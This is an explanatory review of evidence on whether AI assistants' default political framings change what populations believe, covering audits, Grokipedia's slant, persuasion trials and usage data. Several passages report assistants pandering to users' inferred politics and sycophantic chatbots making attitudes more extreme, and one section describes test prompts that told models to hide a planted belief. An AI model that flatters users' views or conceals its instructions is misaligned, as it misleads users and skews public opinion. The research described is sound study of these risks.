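# What evidence could show that AI assistants' default framings change what populations believe

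## The claim and what it would take to show it

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, and some of their questions concern politics and society. Every answer involves choices about what to include, what to emphasise and how to word it. An assistant's default framing is the set of choices it makes when the user has asked for no particular slant. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". Whether this happens is an empirical question, and much of the difficulty is in defining what would count as such an effect.

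### One event, two sentences

In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion once cardiac activity is detectable in the embryo, typically about six weeks into pregnancy. Wikipedia's biography of DeWine reads "he signed the 'Heartbeat Bill'". Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, reads "A longstanding pro-life advocate, he signed the Ohio Heartbeat Bill in April 2019". Both sentences then briefly describe what the law prohibits, in similar terms, though only Grokipedia's mentions the six-week mark. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, ran both sentences through a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a text's author supports conservatives. It gave 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

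A fact-checker would pass both versions. DeWine has opposed abortion throughout his career, so the extra words are true, but they describe him before saying what he did, and they use the label his own side prefers. Koch and Posztos concede that their classifier cannot tell taking sides from describing positions, but they think this sentence points to framing. The Associated Press article *Ohio governor signs ban on abortion after 1st fetal heartbeat* had a third version, in which the bill imposed "one of the most stringent abortion restrictions in the nation". That wording is also selective, and it leans the other way if it leans at all. All three texts use the word "heartbeat", which comes from the law's proponents and which the American Medical Association considers medically inaccurate at that stage. Comparing the texts would not reveal this word choice as framing, because all three share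 it.

Slant, meaning a measurable lean towards one side of a disputed question, exists only relative to a stated comparison text. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) found that on controversial topics Grokipedia gives right-leaning content more prominence than Wikipedia does, but that both encyclopedias mostly use left-leaning framings. Grokipedia is therefore to the right of Wikipedia and to the left of the centre of the researchers' scale, and a headline could report either.

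The DeWine sentence also differs from instructed persuasion, though people often discuss the two together. In the experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, researchers prompted a model to persuade users of a stance chosen in advance. No reader of Grokipedia asked for a case in favour of DeWine. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude between instructed outputs, which a user or a business requests, and uninstructed ones, which it holds to a higher standard. It also lists selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression.

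An assistant can also adapt its answer to the person asking. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. Its answers changed with the politics it could infer. Without that information, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning personas. An encyclopedia is a cleaner example than a chatbot because every reader gets the same page.

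### Compared with what?

The population-level effect of a default framing is the difference between two distributions of beliefs. The first is what a country's adults believe about, say, abortion law, with the assistants they now have. The second is what the same adults would believe on the same day if the default had been different. Nobody can survey the second distribution because it is counterfactual, so every study has to use a stand-in for it, and most disputes about the evidence are about how good the stand-in is.

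The effect of an assistant's default framing depends on what it is compared with. People might otherwise have used another assistant, the same one with different wording, a search engine or an encyclopedia, or they might never have looked the matter up. The effect can differ greatly between these comparisons, even within one experiment. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four political topics, some with a chatbot and the rest with a search engine. The two topics each person did not research served as the control. Researching a topic made people agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, with an estimate of 0.23 in the trial's statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbot and search engine was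 0.02.

The same data can therefore support a report that chatbots move political views to the left, if the chatbot is compared with no research, or a report that they don't, if it is compared with a search engine. The first comparison includes everything people learn from reading about a subject, whatever the source. The second is closer to measuring what assistants add, but its 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, which leaves room for a difference more than half as large as the effect of doing the research at all. Neither comparison tests one default against another, as a developer choosing between two wordings would need.

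### Five links

For an AI assistant's default framing to change what a population believes, the assistant's answers must differ from what people would otherwise have read, and people must read those answers and change their minds because of them. The changes must also last, and they must add up across people rather than cancel out. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Differences in assistants' answers do not show that people's beliefs have changed. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the journalist Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots against survey data on policy preferences and concluded that all of them nudge people away from the extremes. That may well be right, but the tests examined only chatbots, and the effect on people is an inference. Someone who uses an assistant only for spreadsheets never sees its answers on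 abortion law, and someone who does ask about it may already have read several newspaper accounts.

Many experiments from before AI assistants measured how much persuasive messages change minds and how long the change lasts. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021) reports that the usual effect of an opinion piece, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation (explained below). Ten days later, a third to a half of that effect remains. In the one study that Coppock followed for 30 days, the effect had shrunk by day ten and then shrank no further. All of these materials argue a case. Five words before a governor's name presumably have less effect per reading, but a regular user may read such words every week for years, and it is unclear whether repetition would renew the effect faster than it fades.

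Coppock's main finding is that people who disagree with each other respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, participants from an online labour market read a newspaper piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Republicans moved towards the flat tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale, and Democrats, who liked it much less to begin with, moved by 0.54. If default framings work as opinion pieces do, a common default would move everyone's beliefs in the same direction, and the small individual changes would add up to a shift in the average.

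Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about which groups support what, and the DeWine sentence may fall under it. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republican respondents and falls among Democratic ones. "Pro-life advocate" is partly such a cue. It could improve half of Ohioans' opinions of DeWine and worsen the other half's, so the average would hardly move even though the phrase had affected nearly everybody.

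An assistant that mirrors its users produces that pattern more reliably. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, in which brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with the user made attitudes more extreme and more certain. Suppose two neighbours rate their support for a six-week abortion ban at 40 and 60 out of 100, and a month with such a chatbot moves them to 35 and 65. Their average is still 50, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 30. A study that reported only averages would find no effect, so the claim has to concern the whole distribution.

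Changes in belief can also spill over to people who never use an assistant but talk to, read or follow those who do. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates this spillover in a social network where 60% of users communicate through an AI that leans one way on abortion. The long-run average opinion moved in the direction of the lean by up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias, and it moved further when the simulated users were less stubborn. A simulation can show that amplification is possible under its assumptions about how people influence one another, but not whether real people behave that way.

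### How researchers measure an effect

To illustrate the statistical terms, suppose a company recruits 20,000 users of its assistant, which can describe laws like Ohio's as either "heartbeat" laws or "six-week bans". A survey asks how strongly each user supports such a law, from 0 to 100. The average is 50 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, is 25 points, so roughly two thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. Dividing an effect by the SD makes it comparable with effects measured on other scales. A change of 2.5 points is 0.1 SD, about what Coppock would expect from an opinion piece.

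The company now assigns each user by coin toss to either the heartbeat wording or the six-week wording for a month. This random assignment divides devout and secular users, and young and old users, almost equally between the two groups. It does the same for traits that nobody thought to measure. After the month, the heartbeat group averages 51 and the six-week group averages 50. This one-point gap (0.04 SD) is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between people assigned to a condition and people not assigned to it, whether or not the treatment reached them.

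Only 40% of the users asked anything about abortion, so the wording did not reach most of them. If the wording had no influence on who asked, and could affect only those who did, then the whole one-point gap comes from that 40%, and the effect on them is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported. The complier effect measures how strongly the wording affects someone who meets it. The one-point figure is closer to the effect on the population, but it still covers only users. If half the country's adults use the assistant and there is no spillover to non-users, the national average moves by half a point.

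The number of participants matters as well. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap can be distinguished from zero. With 500 in each group, the margin is about 3 points. A true one-point effect would then usually be reported as "no significant difference", which could be mistaken for evidence that the wording of AI answers does not matter.

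Unlike a leaflet, a conversation is partly shaped by the person who receives it, which makes its effect harder to identify. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are randomly assigned to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist steers the exchange back to civility, while the troll opens with an insult and the exchange escalates. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given that chatbot, but identifying the effect of the conversation each person had requires further assumptions, because their characters shaped the conversation and probably shape their opinions too. Similarly, users who quarrel with the assistant about the heartbeat wording will see it more often than users who let it pass, so the two groups differ in more than their exposure to it.

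Often nobody assigns the wordings at random, or nobody publishes the result. Researchers then look for a natural experiment, in which events outside their control expose some people and not others in a way unrelated to their beliefs. For example, a company might switch its assistant from the six-week wording to the heartbeat wording, but a server fault delays the change in the south of the country for three months. Over that time, support among users rises from 50 to 53 percent in the north and from 46 to 48 percent in the south. Support is then five points higher in the north, but four points of that gap existed before the switch. The north's three-point rise can't all be credited to the new wording either, because support also rose in the south, perhaps because of a court ruling. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group,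 which gives an estimated effect of 3 − 2 = 1 point. The method assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the new wording. If support had moved together in both regions for years beforehand, that would make the assumption plausible but wouldn't prove it.

### Why comparing users with non-users shows little

The simplest study would only ask people which assistant they use and what they believe, but people choose whether to use an assistant. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 61% of US adults under 30 used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. In a hypothetical country with only those two age groups, equal in size, suppose the young average 40 on the abortion question, the old average 60, and ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Its users would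 still average about 45 and everyone else about 53.5. That gap of nearly nine points would come entirely from age, and it is much larger than the one point that the wording produced in the invented experiment.

Researchers should compare users and non-users of the same age, but they can only adjust for what the survey measured, and politics also affects which assistant people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

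Asking users whether an assistant has influenced them also gives weak evidence. In a UK survey after the 2024 general election, Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots for political information were almost evenly split on that question. But nobody can observe what these users would have believed without the chatbots. People are also unlikely to report being influenced by a framing they consider neutral, and 62% of these users thought the chatbots were politically neutral.

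Users' beliefs can also shape an assistant's answers. Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models and trained one of each pair on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. Across three model families, the two copies then chose different answers on 12% to 41% of survey questions that they had not seen in training and on which the parties differ widely. In every run, the difference matched the politics of the audience. The 90/10 split was a stress test, so these figures do not estimate how far commercial assistants have drifted. A company can also prevent much of the drift. In a smaller model, pooling the feedback of both audiences cut the disagreement from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. Still, a company that trains its assistant mainly on feedback from its own customers may end up with one that shares their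 views. If a survey found that Grok's users and answers were both to the right of Claude's, one would expect that result even if neither assistant had changed anyone's mind.

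## What assistants say by default, and how many people hear it

Researchers can check the first two of the five links without asking anyone about their beliefs. They use audits to test whether assistants' answers differ from the alternatives, and usage records to find out whether people read the assistants' answers. The audits are much better developed than the usage records.

### How an audit works

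An audit tests how a deployed assistant answers a fixed set of questions. The auditor asks each question many times because the assistant's wording varies from run to run and a single answer may be unrepresentative. People or language models then score the answers, for example from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They also score a comparison text, which may be an encyclopedia, a rival assistant's answers, or the same assistant's answers in another language, to another user or from an earlier version.

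To compare assistants, Hall, Westwood and Grimmer showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments of how the answers leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, though all of these models date from May 2025 or earlier.

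This is perceived slant, and if the facts on a topic favour one party, an accurate answer will look partisan to many readers. The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers look less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, so a sentence that users never see can change a default.

Most audits use language models to score answers, because paying people to read tens of thousands of them is expensive. Hall and his colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would consider biased, so an audit that relies on models needs people to check at least a sample.

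### The same question in two languages

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models political questions about 37 countries, in English and in each country's official language. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with the English answers. For countries with the freest media, the language made little difference.

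That is a correlation, and countries that control their media differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues therefore traced the path from state media to the assistant's answer in one country, China. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched news scripted or curated by the state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but as much as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

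Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested indirectly whether the models had seen state media in training. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages, which suggests that the models had seen similar material in training.

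To find out whether such material changes answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama-2-13b, a downloadable Meta model, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than general Chinese text, so extra training in Chinese does not explain the result. This is the strongest step in the argument because the researchers controlled the cause. But documents added at the end of training probably have more effect than the same documents scattered through the rest of a model's training data, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of state media's effect on ChatGPT.

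Human annotators compared answers from GPT-3.5, a commercial model, to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used for each. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other topics, their choices were close to chance.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the audits in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the core studies on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much national-language answers favoured the government was −0.89. Every model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases.

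Messing's check also showed a weakness in using English as the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. An audit that compared its Chinese answers only with its own English ones would understate its lean towards China, because the English answers lean that way too.

### Refusals scored as neutral

Many assistants decline to take a side on contested subjects, and auditors usually choose to score those refusals at the midpoint of the scale. Suppose an assistant declines 80 of 100 questions about abortion and argues for a total ban in the other 20. If each refusal scores 5 and each argument for a ban scores 0, the average is 4, which would look centrist even though every position the assistant took was at the far end of the scale.

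*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) avoided this by counting refusals separately. The audit covered 7,500 conversations with six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Two language models did the scoring and agreed in 93.9% of cases. Their agreement with a human coder on a sample was good but looser, with 78% of scores within one point. When the user had revealed nothing personal and asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its first answers averaged 6.79 out of 10. The other five models declined at least 98% of the time.

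This audit counts any answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal. Such an answer can still have a default framing, because it has to put one side's arguments first, choose which arguments to include, and call the law either a "heartbeat" law or a "six-week ban". A score for the assistant's stated position doesn't measure these choices, so the five models that declined may have slanted their answers without taking a side.

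One part of the audit does suggest this. Most of the scripted users spent several turns describing their own views on abortion before asking the question, and Timoneda had the judges score the lean of the models' replies to those remarks. DeepSeek's model later declined about three quarters of the direct questions, but its last replies before the question already had an average score of 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones.

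### Answers that depend on the user

The audit mainly tested whether the answer to a question changes depending on who seems to be asking. Timoneda randomly assigned the views that each scripted user expressed, and the users differed in no other way. After expressing those views, each user asked the question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave those conservative users were liberal and some were conservative. Gemma, an open model from Google, declined to take a position every time. Grok moved towards conservative users' views but gave liberals answers near the middle.

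All six models readily adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion presumably comes from training or instructions. On climate change, four of the models gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer, close to the scientific consensus. Gemma declined to answer about half of the sceptics' questions. Grok scored 9.6 with no information about the user and 6.8 with a strong sceptic.

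*AI Pandering* (2026) reports similar behaviour in ChatGPT and Grok, using less rigid conversations. Language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the assistants, without ever stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the assistant moved towards the user's initial view. The assistants also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

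The companies' own tests would mostly miss this. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) commits ChatGPT to being "objective by default" and cites an in-house evaluation of political bias. Timoneda points out that this evaluation varies the slant of about 500 questions but omits the user's identity. Anthropic's evaluation, which uses paired prompts to ask for opposing positions, also consists of single exchanges.

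It is less clear how much of this ordinary users see. Few people discuss abortion for seven turns and then demand a verdict three times. Timoneda also reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their developers' APIs, while the consumer apps add their own instructions.

### The same page for everyone

Grokipedia cannot adapt to its readers, but averages can mislead here too. Koch and Posztos measured a biography's lean by averaging the probability that each sentence was written by someone who supports conservatives, then subtracting the same figure for liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican politicians had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Mike DeWine's was typical, scoring 0.182 on Grokipedia and 0.056 on Wikipedia. The average shift for 590 Democrats was 0.001, which suggests that Grokipedia favours Republicans and treats Democrats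 much as Wikipedia does.

The researchers then compared 1,022 politicians' biographies with their voting records in Congress, using data from November. On both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the further right the biography leaned, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most liberal Democrats to the left and those of more moderate Democrats to the right, so the Democratic average stayed the same. Biographies of Republicans in races where Elon Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra shift. Grokipedia seems to have been partly rewritten in March, but the party averages in November were almost the same as in February.

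Part of this may reflect the positions the biographies describe rather than slant, since Wikipedia's own slope shows that the classifier also reacts to those positions. Length alone does not explain the difference, because the slope was still about twice as steep where the two articles were closest in length. People may also see Grokipedia's wording without visiting the site. By one count that Koch and Posztos cite, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

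### When the default changes

An audit describes an assistant on the day of the test, and developers can change the answers at any time. Timoneda compared Grok 3's answers to the abortion script in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. The table gives the average positions on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User | Grok 3, February | Grok 4.3, July |
|---|---|---|
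| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.8 |
| All users, refusals scored as 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Strongly liberal users had lost an assistant that agreed with them, while conservatives still had one, although the last row shows little change. Grok 4.3 also took positions with conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. The February averages rest on few answers, because Grok 3 usually declined until the user had pressed it twice. Only one language model scored this comparison. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change. A change this large, with a known date, gives researchers an opportunity to measure users' beliefs before and after it.

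Nobody can query Grok 3 any longer, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the conversations. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes routinely saving and comparing answers to detect when a provider has changed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. An auditor asks the same questions on two dates, repeating each one several times. A program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are.

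Some difference will arise by chance, so the program then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates and measures the similarity again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones, it flags a change.

In tests on four models, the method correctly classified 95% to 100% of cases as changed or unchanged. Some of the altered prompts made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The method detected nearly all of these using questions about politics in general. It also made no errors in 50 cases that used a real system prompt from Grok 4.

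These prompts gave the models quite strong views to express, and the test might miss a provider's change of only a few words. It also can't show which way the answers have moved, or whether the cause was a new prompt, a new model or a harmless change of style. An auditor who checked 20 topics every week would get about one false alarm a week at the 5% threshold. The method is therefore best used to trigger a full audit, which would compare the new answers with the old ones.

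### How often people ask

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

Default framing matters when people ask for information, so the 5.75% is the more relevant figure here. The smallest figure, for voting recommendations, attracts attention because they are the most obvious kind of influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican from becoming mayor and asked Claude how to vote strategically. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member. That advice was not a default, because the voter had told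 Claude what she wanted to achieve.

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with assistants depend heavily on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used other Anthropic data, from April and May 2026, and put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, level with home furnishing. Its narrower category covered only conversations that were mainly about politics or public records. Nearly half of these ended in an explanation and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

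People talk to assistants about politics more around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on election day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. People were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races and ballot measures, where they had probably read less elsewhere, so these contests are a sensible place to look for any effect of default framings on votes.

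All of these figures come from Claude. Timoneda cites company reports of more than 900 million users each for OpenAI and Google, and people may use those assistants differently from Claude. Google has published usage data for Gemini, but Free Systems found it too coarse to isolate political questions.

### From conversations to people

Anthropic's percentages are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people had those conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 50 conversations with an assistant in a month, and 0.51% of those 50,000 conversations are about elections or voting. Those 255 conversations could come from 255 different people, about a quarter of the users, or from six people who talk about little else. The effect on public opinion would be very different in the two cases.

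Surveys count people, but their questions tend to be vaguer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that about half of US adults use chatbots and that about 42% of those users search for information with them. These figures imply that about a fifth of US adults look things up with a chatbot, but they don't show how many look up anything political.

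Users of the social network X can publicly call on Grok by tagging it in a post, so researchers can count both accounts and readers. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests with Grok's replies from March to May 2025. About 38% concerned politics, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim. Of the users, 76.8% appeared only once. That last figure probably overstates how casual the use was, because the data are a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked ten times may appear only once.

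The median reply had 44 impressions (times X displayed it) and no likes or reposts, so for most requests the main reader was probably the person who asked. But the few replies that spread widely could account for most of the reading, and the median doesn't reflect them. Bobek and colleagues also studied Grok's first months on X, when many people may just have been trying it out.

Even with perfect usage records, an audit could only help estimate how many people could have seen a slanted answer, because auditors choose their own questions and few users may ask anything similar. The audience can also differ from the one a finding suggests. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when Waight and colleagues ran their audits, so most readers of its Chinese answers were Chinese speakers elsewhere or people who got around the restrictions.

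Exposure alone does not determine the effect on beliefs. GPT-5.5's average of 6.79 on abortion would be close to what many Americans already think, and an answer that repeats a reader's opinion has little to change, though it may make the reader more certain. A reader who wants abortion banned might move towards the answer, or might notice its lean and trust the assistant less. Most of the Americans who judged answers for Hall, Westwood and Grimmer noticed a lean, but the researchers had asked them to look for one. Researchers have to measure beliefs to find out how a slanted answer affects readers who haven't been told to look for a lean.

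## Laboratory trials in which the assistant is told to persuade

In the largest experiments on AI and political opinion, researchers instruct an assistant to argue for one side, pay thousands of people to talk to it, and measure how far their opinions move. A default framing comes with no such instruction, so these trials cannot show directly what defaults do. But they do measure how much a conversation can change an opinion when its whole purpose is to persuade, and a default framing presumably changes opinions less.

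### How a trial works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and wrote down the reasons for their view. Some participants, chosen at random, then talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, while others were in a control group with no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted two to ten turns. Everyone then rated the same statements again, and in the first experiment the researchers followed up with participants a month later.

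The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial rating. The change in the treatment group alone would be a poor measure, because answers drift when people see the same question twice, and people who start near one end of the scale can mostly move only towards the middle.

Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Fewer than 4% dropped out after assignment. Because nearly everyone assigned to a conversation had one, the intention-to-treat effect and the complier effect are almost the same in these trials. Outside a paid survey, the two effects could differ greatly.

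### How far opinions move

The average persuasive conversation in *Levers* moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points if they disagreed with it at the start. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved people 15.9 points.

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version, thought to be the same size, moved them by 11.8. The difference came from the later stages of OpenAI's training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model better at political argument, so a routine update can apparently change how persuasive an assistant is by about a third.

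Lin and colleagues ran similar trials around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (summarised in Vargiu and Nai's 2025 Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In the American trial, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that they then spent about six minutes talking with a chatbot that had been given their explanation and randomly assigned to support one of the candidates.

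These conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the largest shift among Americans was 3.9 points, for likely Trump voters who discussed policy with the pro-Harris chatbot. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved the opinions of people who supported the other side by up to ten points. David Rand, a senior author of both this research and *Levers*, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten Canadians and Poles changed their stated vote, compared with one in 25 Americans. He adds that a stated intention is not the same as a vote.

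Americans had been forming opinions of Trump for a decade, which may explain why their views changed less than those of Canadian and Polish voters. A Massachusetts trial on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which most people probably had weaker views, produced effects of more than ten points. But Canadian and Polish voters also knew their leading candidates, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

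Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement in the same survey. Their two experiments had 19,145 American participants and covered the minimum wage and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. On tuition, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots had more opportunity to argue, since the advertisement lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words.

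In the second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8. Their margins of error overlap, but the difference between the two is clear on the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise.

These numbers look larger than those in *Levers*, but the two sets can't be compared directly because they use different units. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who expressed any support for a policy, so someone who moved one step, from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement, counted in full. In *Levers*, a point is a hundredth of the distance between complete disagreement and complete agreement.

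*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader and found that the AI was more persuasive. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

The evidence is less clear on how much of the effect comes from conversation itself. Some participants in *Levers* only read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved them by 6.1 and 6.9 points respectively. Conversations with the same models had effects 41% and 52% larger. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Levers* experiments were much larger and could detect smaller differences, so they deserve more weight on the value of interaction. The two papers'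 results on tailoring are similar, since giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points in *Levers*.

### Signing a petition

Because moving a slider in a survey takes no effort, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act. Their two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website and give their name and email address. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so merely chatting with an AI cannot explain a difference between the groups.

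The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, not much more than the usual effect of an opinion piece in Coppock's research.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second. With so few data points, a fairly strong relationship could still produce correlations this low. Better evidence comes from the instruction to provide information about the issue, which was among the best at raising support and the worst at producing signatures.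 Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased mainly among people who already had.

Much of the rise in signatures therefore came from people acting on opinions they already held. The chatbots in these experiments also asked people to sign something, which an assistant answering a question about nuclear disarmament normally doesn't do. The 19.7-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what default framings do to beliefs, but it shows that a survey of beliefs could miss a political effect entirely.

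### What is left after a month

In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so an immediate effect of nine points would shrink to between three and four. Rand told AFP that about half of the effect remained in the British research, but the paper's own numbers are lower. In the American election trial, about a third of the effect remained.

These shares are similar to what Coppock found ten days after older kinds of message. The chatbot trials measured opinions only twice after the conversation, immediately and at one month, so they can't show whether the remaining effect had stabilised, as it had in his longest study, or was still shrinking. The one-month results also come only from participants who answered a second survey, who may differ from those who didn't.

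Follow-ups are expensive, and many trials don't include them. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so they ranked newer models by an effect that may mostly disappear. If one model's arguments were more memorable than another's, the ranking could be different a month later.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Even without being told, most people would notice that a chatbot was arguing for something and that the survey then repeated an earlier question. Some may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. A control group doesn't solve this, because people who chatted about something else don't know which answer the researchers might want. The bias can also go the other way, since people who resent being pushed may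 refuse to admit that an argument was good.

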